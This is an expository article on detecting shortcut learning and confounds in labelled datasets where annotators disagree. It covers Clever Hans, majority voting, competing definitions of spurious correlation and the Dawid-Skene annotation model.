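# Detecting shortcuts and confounds in labelled datasets when no single label is correct

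## Labelled data, misleading cues and disagreement: the background

In machine learning, a label is the answer attached to an item in a dataset, such as "pneumonia" for an X-ray, "toxic" for a comment, or "wrong" for a description of what somebody did. A shortcut is a cue that a model relies on to predict the labels, although the labels are about something else. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a classifier that detected pneumonia well in scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly in scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others.

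Researchers usually find such cues by comparing a model's answers with the correct ones. That works for pneumonia because a patient either has it or does not, even if doctors find it hard to tell. Many other labels record judgements on which careful people differ, such as whether a comment is offensive or whether someone treated a relative badly. A dataset may still give each such item a single label, chosen by a vote or a rule, but another panel might have produced a different one.

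### How a classifier learns, and what a test can miss

A classifier is a model that assigns each item one label from a fixed set. Its developers start with items already labelled by annotators, who are usually people and sometimes other models. The labels a project treats as correct when it trains and scores its models are its ground truth.

The simplest text classifiers work by addition. Every word in the vocabulary has a weight *w*, and every item has a number *x* for each word, which reflects how prominent the word is in that item. The classifier computes

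score = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

where *b* is a constant. A positive score yields one label and a negative score the other. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels of the training items as well as possible. Neural networks put a far more complicated function in place of the sum, but they too learn from pairs of items and labels, and the pairs leave open why an item has its label. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, illustrate this with photographs of landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, nobody tells the model what makes a bird a waterbird, and models trained on such pictures often learn the background.

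Developers check a classifier on a test set, a random portion of the data that they keep out of training. This exposes a model that has merely memorised its training items, but not one that relies on a cue running through the whole collection, because a random split puts the cue in both the training and test sets. In a toy example by Geirhos and colleagues, the training pictures always had stars at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules sort these pictures: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by location. All three rules would also sort a test set with the same layout, so the test would not show which one a model had learned. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, their network did no better than random guessing, so it had been going by location. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility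 study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that developers also choose between candidate models on held-out data of this kind, so a model that uses a bad rule can be selected and then pass the final test.

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a popular corpus of real and fake news articles on which classifiers routinely achieve F1 scores above 0.98 out of 1. F1 combines the share of fake articles a model catches with the share of its "fake" labels that are correct. All 21,417 real articles came from one news agency, while the 23,481 fake ones came from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The agency's name appeared in 99.2 percent of the real articles and almost none of the fake ones. A classifier that saw only the "subject" field, and none of the article text, scored 1.000 because the real and fake articles had no subject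 headings in common.

Removing these giveaways (the subject field, the agency's name and duplicate articles) lowered F1 only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Verma traces the remaining signal to editorial style, which shows up weakly across the whole vocabulary. On a separately built collection of political claims, the same models ranked false items above true ones only slightly better than chance, scoring between 0.54 and 0.57 where chance is 0.5. Those claims are much shorter than news articles, so part of the drop may come from the change of genre. Even so, a near-perfect score on the original corpus is poor evidence that a model can tell true from false.

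### Clever Hans

The standard name for this kind of failure comes from a horse named Hans. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a schoolmaster, exhibited Hans, who seemed to read, count and do arithmetic, tapping out his answers with a hoof. A commission investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then settled the question with experiments that he described in *Clever Hans*, published in German in 1907.

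He removed the suspected cue to see whether Hans could still answer correctly. When he showed Hans cards with numerals, the horse tapped the right number in 98 percent of trials if the questioner knew it, and in 8 percent if nobody present could see the card. He then fitted Hans with large blinders. The horse answered correctly in 89 percent of trials when it could see the questioner and in 6 percent when it could not. Hans wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort does not explain the difference.

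An earlier attempt with smaller blinders was much less clear, because in over a third of the trials no one could be sure whether Hans had peered round the edge. This kind of control is reliable only to the extent that it removes the cue. Hans got 72 percent of the doubtful trials right, and anyone who counted them as trials without the cue, as von Osten did, would have concluded that the horse did not need to see anybody.

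The cue was the questioner's posture. Questioners leaned forward a little after asking, which started the horse tapping, and jerked their heads up very slightly when the count reached the right number, which stopped it. Pfungst confirmed this by giving the signals deliberately. He asked for 13, stayed bent until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20.

Machine-learning researchers now call it "Clever Hans" behaviour when a model relies on such a cue. They also run Pfungst's control in reverse, keeping the suspected cue and removing everything the task is supposed to require. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a paper on clinical speech recordings, describes how Liu and colleagues used only the silent stretches of recordings to classify speakers as having Alzheimer's disease or not, with nearly 100 percent accuracy. That result more likely came from recording conditions than from anything about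 how the patients spoke.

### From several answers to one label

Many projects ask several annotators about each item and then merge the answers, usually by majority vote, which keeps the most frequent answer and drops the rest. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) calls the result a "hard label", which is stored as a 0 or a 1 when there are two possible answers. The review *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) found that majority voting was the most common way of settling labels, at 34 percent. For 46 percent of labelling datasets, the builders explained their method unclearly or not at all. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, counts 48 that take a simple majority and 9 that discard the items on which annotators disagreed.

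In *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) accepts majority vote for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether a picture contains a bird, but objects to it for questions such as whether a comment is toxic. If 95 percent of people would say that a picture contains a bird, a random panel of five will return the opposite majority about 0.1 percent of the time, so the vote filters out occasional mistakes. But if 55 percent of readers find a comment toxic, a panel of five will return "not toxic" about 41 percent of the time. The dataset stores a single label in both cases, so its users can't tell from the label how much people agreed.

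### Inference, toxicity and moral verdicts

Research on misleading cues and on disagreement draws heavily on three kinds of data.

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Sentence A might be "A man in a yellow raincoat is waiting for a bus", and sentence B "It is raining." The annotator chooses between "B follows from A", "B contradicts A" and "neither". Annotators who require strict deduction would choose "neither" here, while those who judge by what is likely could choose "B follows from A". In many of these datasets, crowd workers wrote sentence B to fit a given label, and their writing habits left patterns that predict the label. Researchers call these patterns annotation artifacts.

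Toxicity datasets consist of online comments labelled for how offensive they are. One comment might be a reply under a news story: "You obviously stopped reading at the headline." Annotators need some definition of toxicity to label it. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of language models as annotators, includes one set of instructions with a scale from "not toxic" to "very toxic". These instructions define "toxic" as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and somewhat likely to make someone leave a discussion. A definition like this narrows what annotators have to judge, but they can still disagree about what is rude.

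Moral verdicts on everyday conflicts come largely from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. A typical post might run: "My sister asked me to keep her dog during her honeymoon. I refused, because last time it chewed my sofa, and she had to pay for a kennel." Commenters answer with one of five tags. The table gives each tag's meaning and how often commenters used it in a sample of 2,500 posts. The sample comes from a dataset that Lourie, Le Bras and Choi built from the forum for their paper *Scruples* (2020).

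| Tag | Short for | Who is in the wrong | Share of judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| YTA | you're the asshole | the person who posted | 29.8% |
| NTA | not the asshole | the other party | 54.4% |
| ESH | everyone sucks here | everyone involved | 4.8% |
| NAH | no assholes here | nobody | 8.9% |
| INFO | more information needed | undecided | 2.1% |

The official verdict on a post is the tag of its highest-scoring comment, not the result of a majority vote. Readers vote comments up or down, and a bot assigns the tag after 18 hours (Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues, 2022, *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*). According to *amitheasshole flairs*, a web page of counts from the forum, 72 percent of verdicts between November 2022 and April 2023 were NTA, so a program that always answered "NTA" would have matched the official verdict that often without reading a post.

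Researchers who use the forum do not all take the official verdict as their label. Lourie and colleagues count the tags in the comments and take the most frequent one. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, first merge the tags into two groups, at fault (YTA and ESH) and not at fault (NTA and NAH). The choice of method can reverse a label. Suppose 100 people comment on the dog, and 40 write NTA, 30 YTA, 25 ESH and 5 NAH. The poster is not at fault if the label is the most frequent tag, but at fault by 55 to 45 if the tags are merged first. The official verdict depends on which comment got the most votes, so it could be any of the four.

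Near-even splits like this one occur. Chen and colleagues selected 135 dilemmas with at least 50 verdicts each, whose verdicts range from full consensus to an almost equal division. They deliberately picked divisive posts, so their sample does not show how common such splits are on the forum as a whole.

### Wrong labels and disputed labels

A dataset might list two comments as toxic. Only one annotator saw the first, "Thanks, the second link works," and pressed the wrong key. The second is the remark about stopping at the headline, which three out of five annotators found toxic. If fifty more people rated each comment, the first label would change to "not toxic" and stay there, but people would probably still be divided on the second. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) recounts that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found such disagreement even in inference data, where it persisted as more ratings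 came in.

The first label is an error, and the second comment is a contested item, meaning that careful annotators still label it differently. Plank reserves "error" for differences that come from causes such as lapses of attention, and calls plausible differences "human label variation". In practice, someone has to look at the items to tell the two apart. The annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, reviewed their disagreements with each other's answers visible. They corrected the mistakes they noticed and recorded the apparent cause of each disagreement.

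Most methods of finding shortcuts look for cases where a model departs from the correct label, so they are hard to apply to items whose label is contested. To test whether a bird classifier relies on the background, a researcher can collect pictures of landbirds in front of water and count how many the model classifies as waterbirds. Each of these is a mistake, and together they show that the model uses the water as a cue. Suppose instead that a toxicity classifier relies on the word "you", and a researcher finds that it classifies as toxic many comments that contain "you" and are labelled "not toxic". If the annotators split three to two on those comments, the model's output matches the judgement of two annotators in five, and a new panel might well have labelled the comments toxic.

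Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder", but add that people often have clear expectations about it. This is true for stars and moons. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, argue that correctness is undefined for moral verdicts, which changes what an unstable answer means. A model that gives two different answers to the same sum, worded in two ways, must be wrong at least once, but it can give two different verdicts on the same quarrel without being wrong.

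Pfungst's experiments suggest that part of the work of detecting shortcuts can be done without a correct answer. In the test with the numeral cards, he had to know the number on the card to count the horse's successes. When he steered Hans to 20, he needed only to see that the taps followed his posture, which they would have done whatever the question was. But that test shows only what the answer depends on, not whether it should. Everyone agrees that a questioner's posture has no bearing on a sum, but there is less agreement about whether a poster's age, or an apology at the end of the story, should affect a moral verdict.

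## What makes a correlation spurious

Machine-learning researchers usually discuss disputes like the one over whether an apology should affect a moral verdict in terms of correlations. They call a correlation between a cue and a label "spurious" if a model should not rely on it. But they disagree about what makes a correlation spurious, so the same cue can be spurious under one definition but not another.

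### Spurious correlations, shortcuts and confounds

A confound is part of the process that produced the data, a spurious correlation is a pattern in the dataset, and a shortcut is a feature that a model relies on because of that pattern. In the pneumonia example, the hospital is the confound because it tied the labels to something other than the disease. The resulting link between the metal token and the label "pneumonia" is a spurious correlation. A researcher could find it by counting scans, without training a model. The token became a shortcut when a classifier relied on it.

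A dataset can contain spurious correlations that a given model never uses. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, therefore has two stages. It first looks for attributes *a* that shift the probability of a label *y*, so that P(*y* | *a*) ≠ P(*y*), and then checks which of them the trained model relies on.

Many papers use these terms interchangeably, and some call the shortcut itself a "confounder". Steinmann and colleagues recommend keeping that word for its causal meaning, a common cause of two things. A common cause need not be a mistake in how the data was collected. In their bird example, the common cause is the bird, whose build and abilities determine both where it lives and whether it counts as a waterbird. Waterbirds and water therefore occur together in nature as well as in photographs. Other correlations come only from sampling, for instance if all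 the waterbird pictures in a collection carry a photographer's signature and the landbird pictures do not.

### How researchers use the word

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal and arises by coincidence or from a common cause. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), a paper on the memory of AI agents, uses the word this way, but few papers do. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers to see what researchers object to when they call a correlation spurious. They read 65 of the papers closely to develop categories, then applied the categories to the other 222. A paper could fall under more than one category.

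| Objection to the correlation | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It does not hold on new data (generalizability) | 126 | 44% |
| It has nothing to do with the task (relevance) | 104 | 36% |
| Relying on it does harm (harmfulness) | 80 | 28% |
| A person would not use it (human-likeness) | 53 | 18% |
| It is not causal | 12 | 4% |

A correlation that generalizes well can still be harmful. Bell and Wang point out that comments mentioning minority groups are toxic more often, because those groups attract abuse. The link is stable, so a model that uses it may do well on new data, but it will also flag harmless comments that contain the word "gay" or "lesbian". A developer might keep the correlation because it generalizes, but would want to remove it because of the harm.

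None of these objections is enough by itself to show that a correlation is spurious. No correlation holds in every conceivable dataset, so anyone who appeals to generalizability has to choose which datasets matter, and Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely do. Appeals to human-likeness have a similar problem, because people differ even in something as basic as visual perception.

Steinmann and colleagues formally define spurious correlations in terms of relevance. The people who set the task choose a set of relevant features, and any correlation between the label and a feature outside that set is spurious. If they wanted to sort birds by habitat instead of by type, the background would be relevant and the bird's own features would not. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) makes the same division, with an input *x* = (*x*_c, *a*) made up of causal features *x*_c and a spurious attribute *a*. The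 paper concerns an agent that learned to answer factual questions by searching the web and mathematical questions by running code. In training, a pair of formatting tags accompanied the factual questions, and when the same tags appeared on a mathematical question, the agent searched the web.

This definition works for clear cases such as formatting tags, which are plainly not a good reason to search the web. It can't settle whether a correlation with apologies is spurious, because someone must first decide whether apologies are relevant.

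### Competency problems

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a definition that needs no such decision about each cue. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no single feature should carry any information about the label. If *x*ᵢ is a feature, such as the presence of a particular word, and there are *k* possible labels, then

*p*(*y* | *x*ᵢ) = 1/*k* for every label *y*.

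"Competency Problems: On Finding and Removing Artifacts in Language Data" defines a competency problem as a task in which no single word, taken alone, gives information about the label. Under this definition, any correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, whatever the word means. In film reviews labelled positive or negative, "amazing" should therefore appear equally often with each label. A competent speaker knows that the word can occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and does not judge a review by that word alone.

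Actual collections of reviews look nothing like this, and Gardner and colleagues model the reason as a biased choice. Imagine a person drawing reviews from a perfectly balanced pool. Whenever a negative review containing "amazing" turns up, they discard it with probability *r* and draw again. They keep all the positive reviews with the word but only a fraction 1 − *r* of the negative ones, so the share of positive reviews among those that contain "amazing" becomes

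0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − *r*)) = 1 / (2 − *r*).

With *r* = 0, half of the reviews containing the word are positive; with *r* = 0.5, two thirds are, and with *r* = 1, all of them are. Collecting more data in the same way does not change this share but makes the imbalance easier to detect, and a statistical test for such cues relies on this.

The definition is stricter than necessary about the balance of labels. On r/AmItheAsshole, 72 percent of official verdicts were NTA in the period counted, so a word scattered at random over the posts would also come with NTA 72 percent of the time and would fail the test. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, notes that the argument works equally well if the condition is independence, *p*(*y* | *x*ᵢ) = *p*(*y*), which such a word would satisfy.

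A more serious objection is that the same reasoning applies to combinations of words. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a training set of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the set meets the condition. A model could still memorise the pairs, and would then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". If single words are suspect because context can reverse their meaning, then pairs and longer combinations are suspect too. But if every combination of words up to the length of the longest text is balanced, the dataset contains nothing to learn.

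Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that such a dataset is desirable. People are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader who knows nothing else about a particular gift is right to assume that the recipient was happy. Gardner and colleagues themselves say that the correlation with "amazing" is useful for classifying reviews accurately, and is "a red herring" only when the aim is to test whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment. Their definition therefore depends on a decision about purpose, although that decision is made once for the whole task. The definition suits a test of language understanding better than a content filter.

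### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from what happens when somebody changes the cue. If a restaurant review goes from "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food", a model that predicts sentiment should give the same answer. Let *Z* be whatever should not affect the prediction, here the cuisine, and let *X*(*z*) be the text as it would have been if *Z* had had the value *z* and everything else had stayed the same. A model *f* is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if

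*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′)) for all values *z* and *z*′.

This formula contains no label, so one can check whether the two answers agree without knowing whether either is correct, much as Pfungst could see the horse's taps follow his posture without asking it a sum. Choosing *Z* does require judgement, which Veitch and colleagues leave to the analyst. They say, for instance, that using a film's genre to predict a reviewer's rating may or may not be reasonable, depending on the application.

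In practice, nobody has the second text. Researchers can write one, which has its own difficulties, or they can look for a pattern that an invariant model must show in ordinary data. Veitch and colleagues derive such patterns and find that they depend on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

Readers vote on whether a product review is helpful after reading it, so the text causes the label. An invariant model's predictions must then be statistically independent of *Z*, provided that data collection did not select items by *Z* and label together. When a reviewer gives a film two stars and then explains why, the label causes the text. In this case, the predictions must be independent of *Z* among items with the same label, which cannot be checked without labels.

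Enforcing the wrong independence condition can make a model more sensitive to the feature it is meant to ignore. Veitch and colleagues trained models to predict from a product's reviews whether it was in the "Clothing" category, and penalised them when their predictions varied with the review's star rating, which stood in for sentiment. Product category affects what reviewers write, so the penalty needed to compare reviews with the same label. Models trained with a penalty that ignored the label were more sensitive to swapped adjectives than models trained without a penalty.

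Datasets of judgements differ in whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) treats content moderation labels as effects of the text. The verdicts that commenters give on a quarrel they have read about depend on the text in the same way. But in inference datasets, workers often wrote the second sentence to fit a label they had been given.

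### Pizza, sushi and negation

To compare the two definitions, Eisenstein built a toy language in which the answers are easy to calculate. Every sentence has a dish, a verb phrase and an adjective, as in "the pizza was delicious". The sentiment depends only on the adjective and the verb phrase, which may be negated.

Suppose half the sentences are about pizza and half about sushi, half are positive, and the reviewers tend to prefer pizza. A number α between −1 and 1 measures this preference, and a sentence about pizza is positive with probability (1 + α)/2. With α = 0.6, 80 percent of sentences about pizza are positive, so the word "pizza" predicts the label and fails the competency condition. But changing "pizza" to "sushi" in a sentence does not change its sentiment. This is the classic spurious correlation, and it would reverse if the reviewers preferred sushi.

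Suppose that 90 percent of positive sentences have the form "was delicious" and the rest "wasn't disappointing", while 90 percent of negative sentences have the form "was disappointing" and the rest "wasn't delicious". A sentence with "delicious" is then positive 90 percent of the time. The adjective therefore also fails the competency condition, although changing it to "disappointing" does reverse the sentiment. The correlation arises because people usually don't negate, not because anyone chose the sentences in a biased way. Eisenstein objects that Gardner and colleagues attribute such correlations too narrowly to bias.

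If negated and plain sentences were equally common for both labels, half of the sentences containing "delicious" would be positive, and so would half of those containing "wasn't". Neither word alone would predict the label, so both would pass. Yet deleting the negation from "the pizza wasn't delicious" would still reverse its meaning. A cue can therefore affect the label without predicting it, and the reverse is also possible. Eisenstein concludes that identifying dangerous correlations requires knowledge of the subject, and advises looking first at cues that predict the label even though changing them would not alter it.

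### Necessity and sufficiency

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate two kinds of cue that researchers had been calling spurious. The title "Titanic" in a film review is irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film. The word "not" in an inference item matters a great deal, but nobody can tell from "not" alone whether two sentences contradict each other. Joshi and colleagues express the difference with two probabilities, where *Y*(…) stands for the label that an item would have after an edit:

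PN = *p*( *Y*(*X*ᵢ ≠ *x*ᵢ) ≠ *y* | *X*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ, *Y* = *y* )

PS = *p*( *Y*(*X*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ) = *y* | *X*ᵢ ≠ *x*ᵢ, *Y* ≠ *y* )

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that an item with both the feature and the label would change label if something else replaced the feature. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that an item with neither would gain the label if the feature were added. If someone replaces "not" in 100 contradictory sentence pairs and 80 stop being contradictory, PN is 0.8. If they insert "not" into 100 pairs that aren't contradictory and 30 become so, PS is 0.3.

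Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS, which is 0.7 in this made-up case. They concede that this may be too strict for language, since some context can override the effect of almost any word, and suggest that a high PS is enough in practice. "Titanic" and "not" both have a low PS, but PN is low for "Titanic" and high for "not".

When repairing a model, it matters whether a cue merely correlates with the label or is also needed to predict it. Joshi and colleagues compared two cues in an inference dataset. One was a pair of exclamation marks, which they had added to correlate with the label "neither", and the other was the proportion of words shared by the two sentences. Erasing the information about exclamation marks from a model's internal representation hardly changed its accuracy. Erasing word overlap caused a large drop, because the model needed overlap, in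 combination with other features, to get the answer right.

Both probabilities depend on the label an edited item would have. Sometimes that label is obvious, as with film titles, but otherwise a person has to read the edited items and label them.

### "Amazing", "not", dialect and "lied"

The table applies these definitions, except the definition by relevance, to four cues. Under that definition, whether a cue is spurious is simply what the people who set the task have already decided.

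| Cue | Competency condition | Counterfactual invariance | Necessity and sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "amazing" in a film review | spurious | sound, as changing it usually changes the sentiment | close to sufficient, so only slightly spurious |
| "not" in inference data | spurious | a poor choice for *Z*, as changing it often changes the answer | necessary but insufficient, so spurious |
| dialect in toxicity data | spurious if it predicts the label | spurious if the analyst decides that dialect should not matter | depends on whether annotators' labels change with dialect |
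| "lied" in a moral story | spurious if it predicts the label | depends on whether the analyst thinks lying matters | depends on whose moral judgement supplies the labels |

"Amazing" is the easiest case. It predicts praise because of what it means, and few people who want a working review classifier would remove it, though its weight may vary from one collection to another. Feder and colleagues make a similar point about "boring", which may be a stronger sign of a negative review for a book than for a kitchen appliance. They do not call that correlation spurious, because the word has a direct causal connection with the label, but a researcher who cared only about generalizability might.

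The correlation between "not" and the contradiction label is partly legitimate and partly a confound. The word does create contradictions, but crowd workers asked to write a contradiction also tended to use a negation, as Joshi and colleagues note, so the dataset exaggerates the link. Veitch and colleagues nevertheless used the presence of negation words as their *Z* in an inference dataset and penalised models whose predictions varied with it among items that had the same label. Accuracy improved markedly on the combination of label and negation where the models did worst, while overall accuracy fell only slightly.

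That result still allows a model to use "not". A classifier that got every pair right would satisfy the condition, since its predictions would not vary among items with the same label, and it could get every pair right only by reading the negations. The condition removes the exaggeration because correct labels mark where the legitimate effect of "not" ends, but contested items have no single correct label to mark that point.

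Dialect raises doubts about the annotators' own judgement. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) cites Sap and colleagues' finding that publicly available hate-speech detectors tended to give higher toxicity scores to posts in African-American Vernacular English. Many people would choose dialect as *Z* because they think it should not count, but testing a model for invariance would require changing a post's dialect and nothing else. Feder and colleagues show how unclear that can be even between American and British English, where "colors" becomes "colours" but it is uncertain whether "congress" should become "parliament". A word that is friendly in one dialect may be an insult in another, so keeping the word can change how offensive the post is.

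Necessity is a worse test here. If annotators rate a remark as more offensive when it is in African-American English, then changing the dialect changes the label, and the probability of necessity (PN) is high. The definition would then classify the dialect as a necessary feature of toxicity because the annotators are prejudiced. Avoiding this would require labels from people who know the dialect, or a labelling rule that forbids taking dialect into account. Either choice means deciding whose judgement the labels should record.

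Researchers have also made opposite decisions about how to treat words associated with toxicity. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* excludes words in a hate-speech lexicon from the search, on the grounds that they indicate toxicity and so cannot be artifacts. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) measures how strongly toxicity labels correlate with a list of trigger words, and counts a weaker correlation as an improvement.

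Lying differs from the other three because many people would give it as their reason for a verdict. *Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) is a dataset of 12,000 short stories in which a character can achieve a goal by a moral or an immoral action. Crowd workers wrote both actions to fit a stated norm, under instructions to avoid morally charged words such as "assaulted" and "steal" so that single words would not give away the answer.

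Some words can reveal whether an action is labelled moral or immoral. Emelin and colleagues identified 100 words that occurred mostly in moral or mostly in immoral actions, and kept them out of one test set. A classifier that saw only the action was 79 percent accurate on that set and 84 percent accurate on a test set designed around unfamiliar norms. When it also saw the norm, the situation and the character's intention, its accuracy rose to 92 and 93 percent, respectively. The smaller gap suggests that a model relies less on those words when it has the rest of the story, but the two sets differ in other ways, so the gaps only roughly measure how much the words helped.

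To decide whether "lied" is a shortcut or a reason, it helps to separate the word from the act. In one invented story, Priya would rather take a friend to a concert than her brother, so she tells him it has sold out. In another, a man was following Tom's sister, and Tom lied to him about which way she had gone. A model that relied on the word "lied" would miss Priya's lie and condemn Tom for his. In Priya's case the model would be using a shortcut, since almost everyone would agree that she had lied.

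Tom's case is harder. To someone who believes that lying is always wrong, adding a lie to any story makes the action wrong, so PS is 1 and the spuriousness of lying is zero. Most people would probably excuse Tom, and for them a lie counts against an action but doesn't always make it wrong. "Lied" is then a shortcut to the extent that a model gives it more weight than they do. The instruction to avoid "steal" makes sense as a test of whether a model can recognise a theft from its description, but less sense as a claim that stealing is irrelevant to whether an action is wrong.

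In *Moral Stories*, classifier accuracy rose to 99 percent once the classifier was also given each action's consequences, because workers tended to write good consequences for good actions and bad ones for bad actions. Emelin and colleagues say that the model can solve the task using the sentiment of the consequence, but that the pattern arguably mostly reflects reality. Someone who judges actions by their results would not call using the consequences a shortcut.

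### What each definition takes for granted

The competency condition requires neither a correct label nor a judgement about each cue. A researcher can calculate *p*(*y* | *x*ᵢ) from majority votes or from every annotator's answers separately, and contested items don't invalidate the calculation. But the definition doesn't distinguish a word like "amazing" from a formatting tag. It also depends on what counts as a simple feature, which Gardner and colleagues admit is somewhat arbitrary.

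Counterfactual invariance, like the definition by relevance, assumes that someone has already decided what should not matter. Researchers can check it without correct labels if they have both the original and counterfactual versions of a text. With only one version, they may still be able to check it without labels if the labels came from readers judging the text. If writers instead produced the text to fit a given label, the check uses the labels, and any errors in them affect the result.

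Necessity and sufficiency don't require a list of irrelevant features, because they determine relevance from how labels change when items are edited. They depend most heavily on a known label, since every edited item needs one. Suppose five annotators vote three to two that a comment is toxic, and after an edit they vote two to three. PN would count the edit as a full reversal because the majority label changed, even though the number of toxic votes fell by only one.

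## What it means to have no single ground truth, and whether shortcuts can then exist

A contested item may have no correct label, and then it is unclear what a model gets wrong by relying on a shortcut. Whether the item has a correct label depends on why its annotators disagree.

### Why annotators disagree

Annotators give different labels for at least four reasons. The table gives an invented example of each reason and a sign that a researcher could use to recognise it.

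| Source | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | An annotator reads "I never hit him" as "I hit him" and answers "wrong" | The annotator changes the label on a second look |
| Missing information | "Nice work, genius" could be a joke between friends or a jibe at a stranger | Labels converge once annotators see the rest of the conversation |
| Unclear question | Some annotators take "Is this offensive?" to mean "Does it offend you?", others "Would it offend most readers?" | Labels converge once the question says which |
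| Differing values | A woman stops lending money to her brother, who gambles. Some annotators put family first, others her right to spend her money as she likes | Labels stay apart after a second look, with full context and a precise question |

All four signs depend on changing something and seeing whether the labels change. The split in the votes alone doesn't show what caused it, and inferring a cause from it can be circular. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, point out that people take disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective, then use the task's subjectivity to explain the disagreement. They also separate variation between annotators from variation within one annotator. A 50–50 split could come from a hundred people who are each certain, or from a hundred who are each torn and might answer differently tomorrow.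 Asking the same people again would distinguish the two.

The sign of differing values is the least reliable, because it is only the disagreement that remains when the other explanations fail. Annotators who still disagree may instead lack a fact that nobody thought to give them.

Plank's term "human label variation" covers everything in the table except slips. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the different views cannot all be right, and sometimes several labels are correct. But the sources of variation she groups together have different consequences for shortcuts. "Nice work, genius" probably has a correct label that annotators could give if they knew who was speaking to whom, so a model that calls it toxic because of an irrelevant word can be incorrect. Only differing values, and perhaps questions that nobody can make precise, leave an item without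 a correct label even when the annotators know everything relevant.

### One hidden label per item

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) estimated how often each observer makes mistakes in compiling a patient's record when the patient's true response is not available. Their model, which combines conflicting answers, later became a standard tool for crowdsourced labels.

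It gives every item *i* a true category *z*ᵢ that nobody observes. A proportion π*ₖ* of items belong to category *k*. Each annotator *j* has a table of probabilities θ*ⱼ*(*l* | *k*), the chance that *j* answers *l* when the true category is *k*. If *y*ᵢ*ⱼ* is the label that *j* actually gave to item *i*, the likelihood of the whole dataset is

*L*(π, θ) = ∏ᵢ Σ*ₖ* π*ₖ* ∏*ⱼ* θ*ⱼ*(*y*ᵢ*ⱼ* | *k*),

where the last product covers the annotators who labelled item *i*. For each category that might be the true one, the formula multiplies how common the category is by the chance that each annotator would have answered as they did. It adds these products up, since nobody knows which category is true, and multiplies the sums across items.

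The fitting procedure alternates between two steps. Starting from a guess such as the majority votes, it estimates how common each category is and how reliable each annotator is. It then uses those estimates to recalculate the probability of each category for each item,

P(*z*ᵢ = *k* | labels) ∝ π*ₖ* ∏*ⱼ* θ*ⱼ*(*y*ᵢ*ⱼ* | *k*),

and repeats both steps until the numbers settle.

The result can overrule a majority. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), work through a case with two categories, which one can think of as "toxic" (20 percent of items) and "not toxic" (80 percent). Two annotators answer "toxic" and one answers "not toxic". The two who say "toxic" are unreliable: they give that answer to 40 and 30 percent of harmless items, and to 75 and 65 percent of toxic ones. The third misses only 10 percent of toxic items and recognises 80 percent of harmless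 ones. The two products are

toxic: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975

not toxic: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

so the probability that the item is toxic is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11 percent, despite the vote of two to one.

The sum over *k* assumes a single truth, because it runs over possible labels, exactly one of which is true for item *i* regardless of who is answering. The product over annotators also assumes that their answers are independent once the true label is fixed, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes as the key assumption. People who share a dialect or a religion will often violate it by departing from the supposed truth together. As *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes, the model also has no term for an item's difficulty, so it can explain disagreement only by the annotators' error rates.

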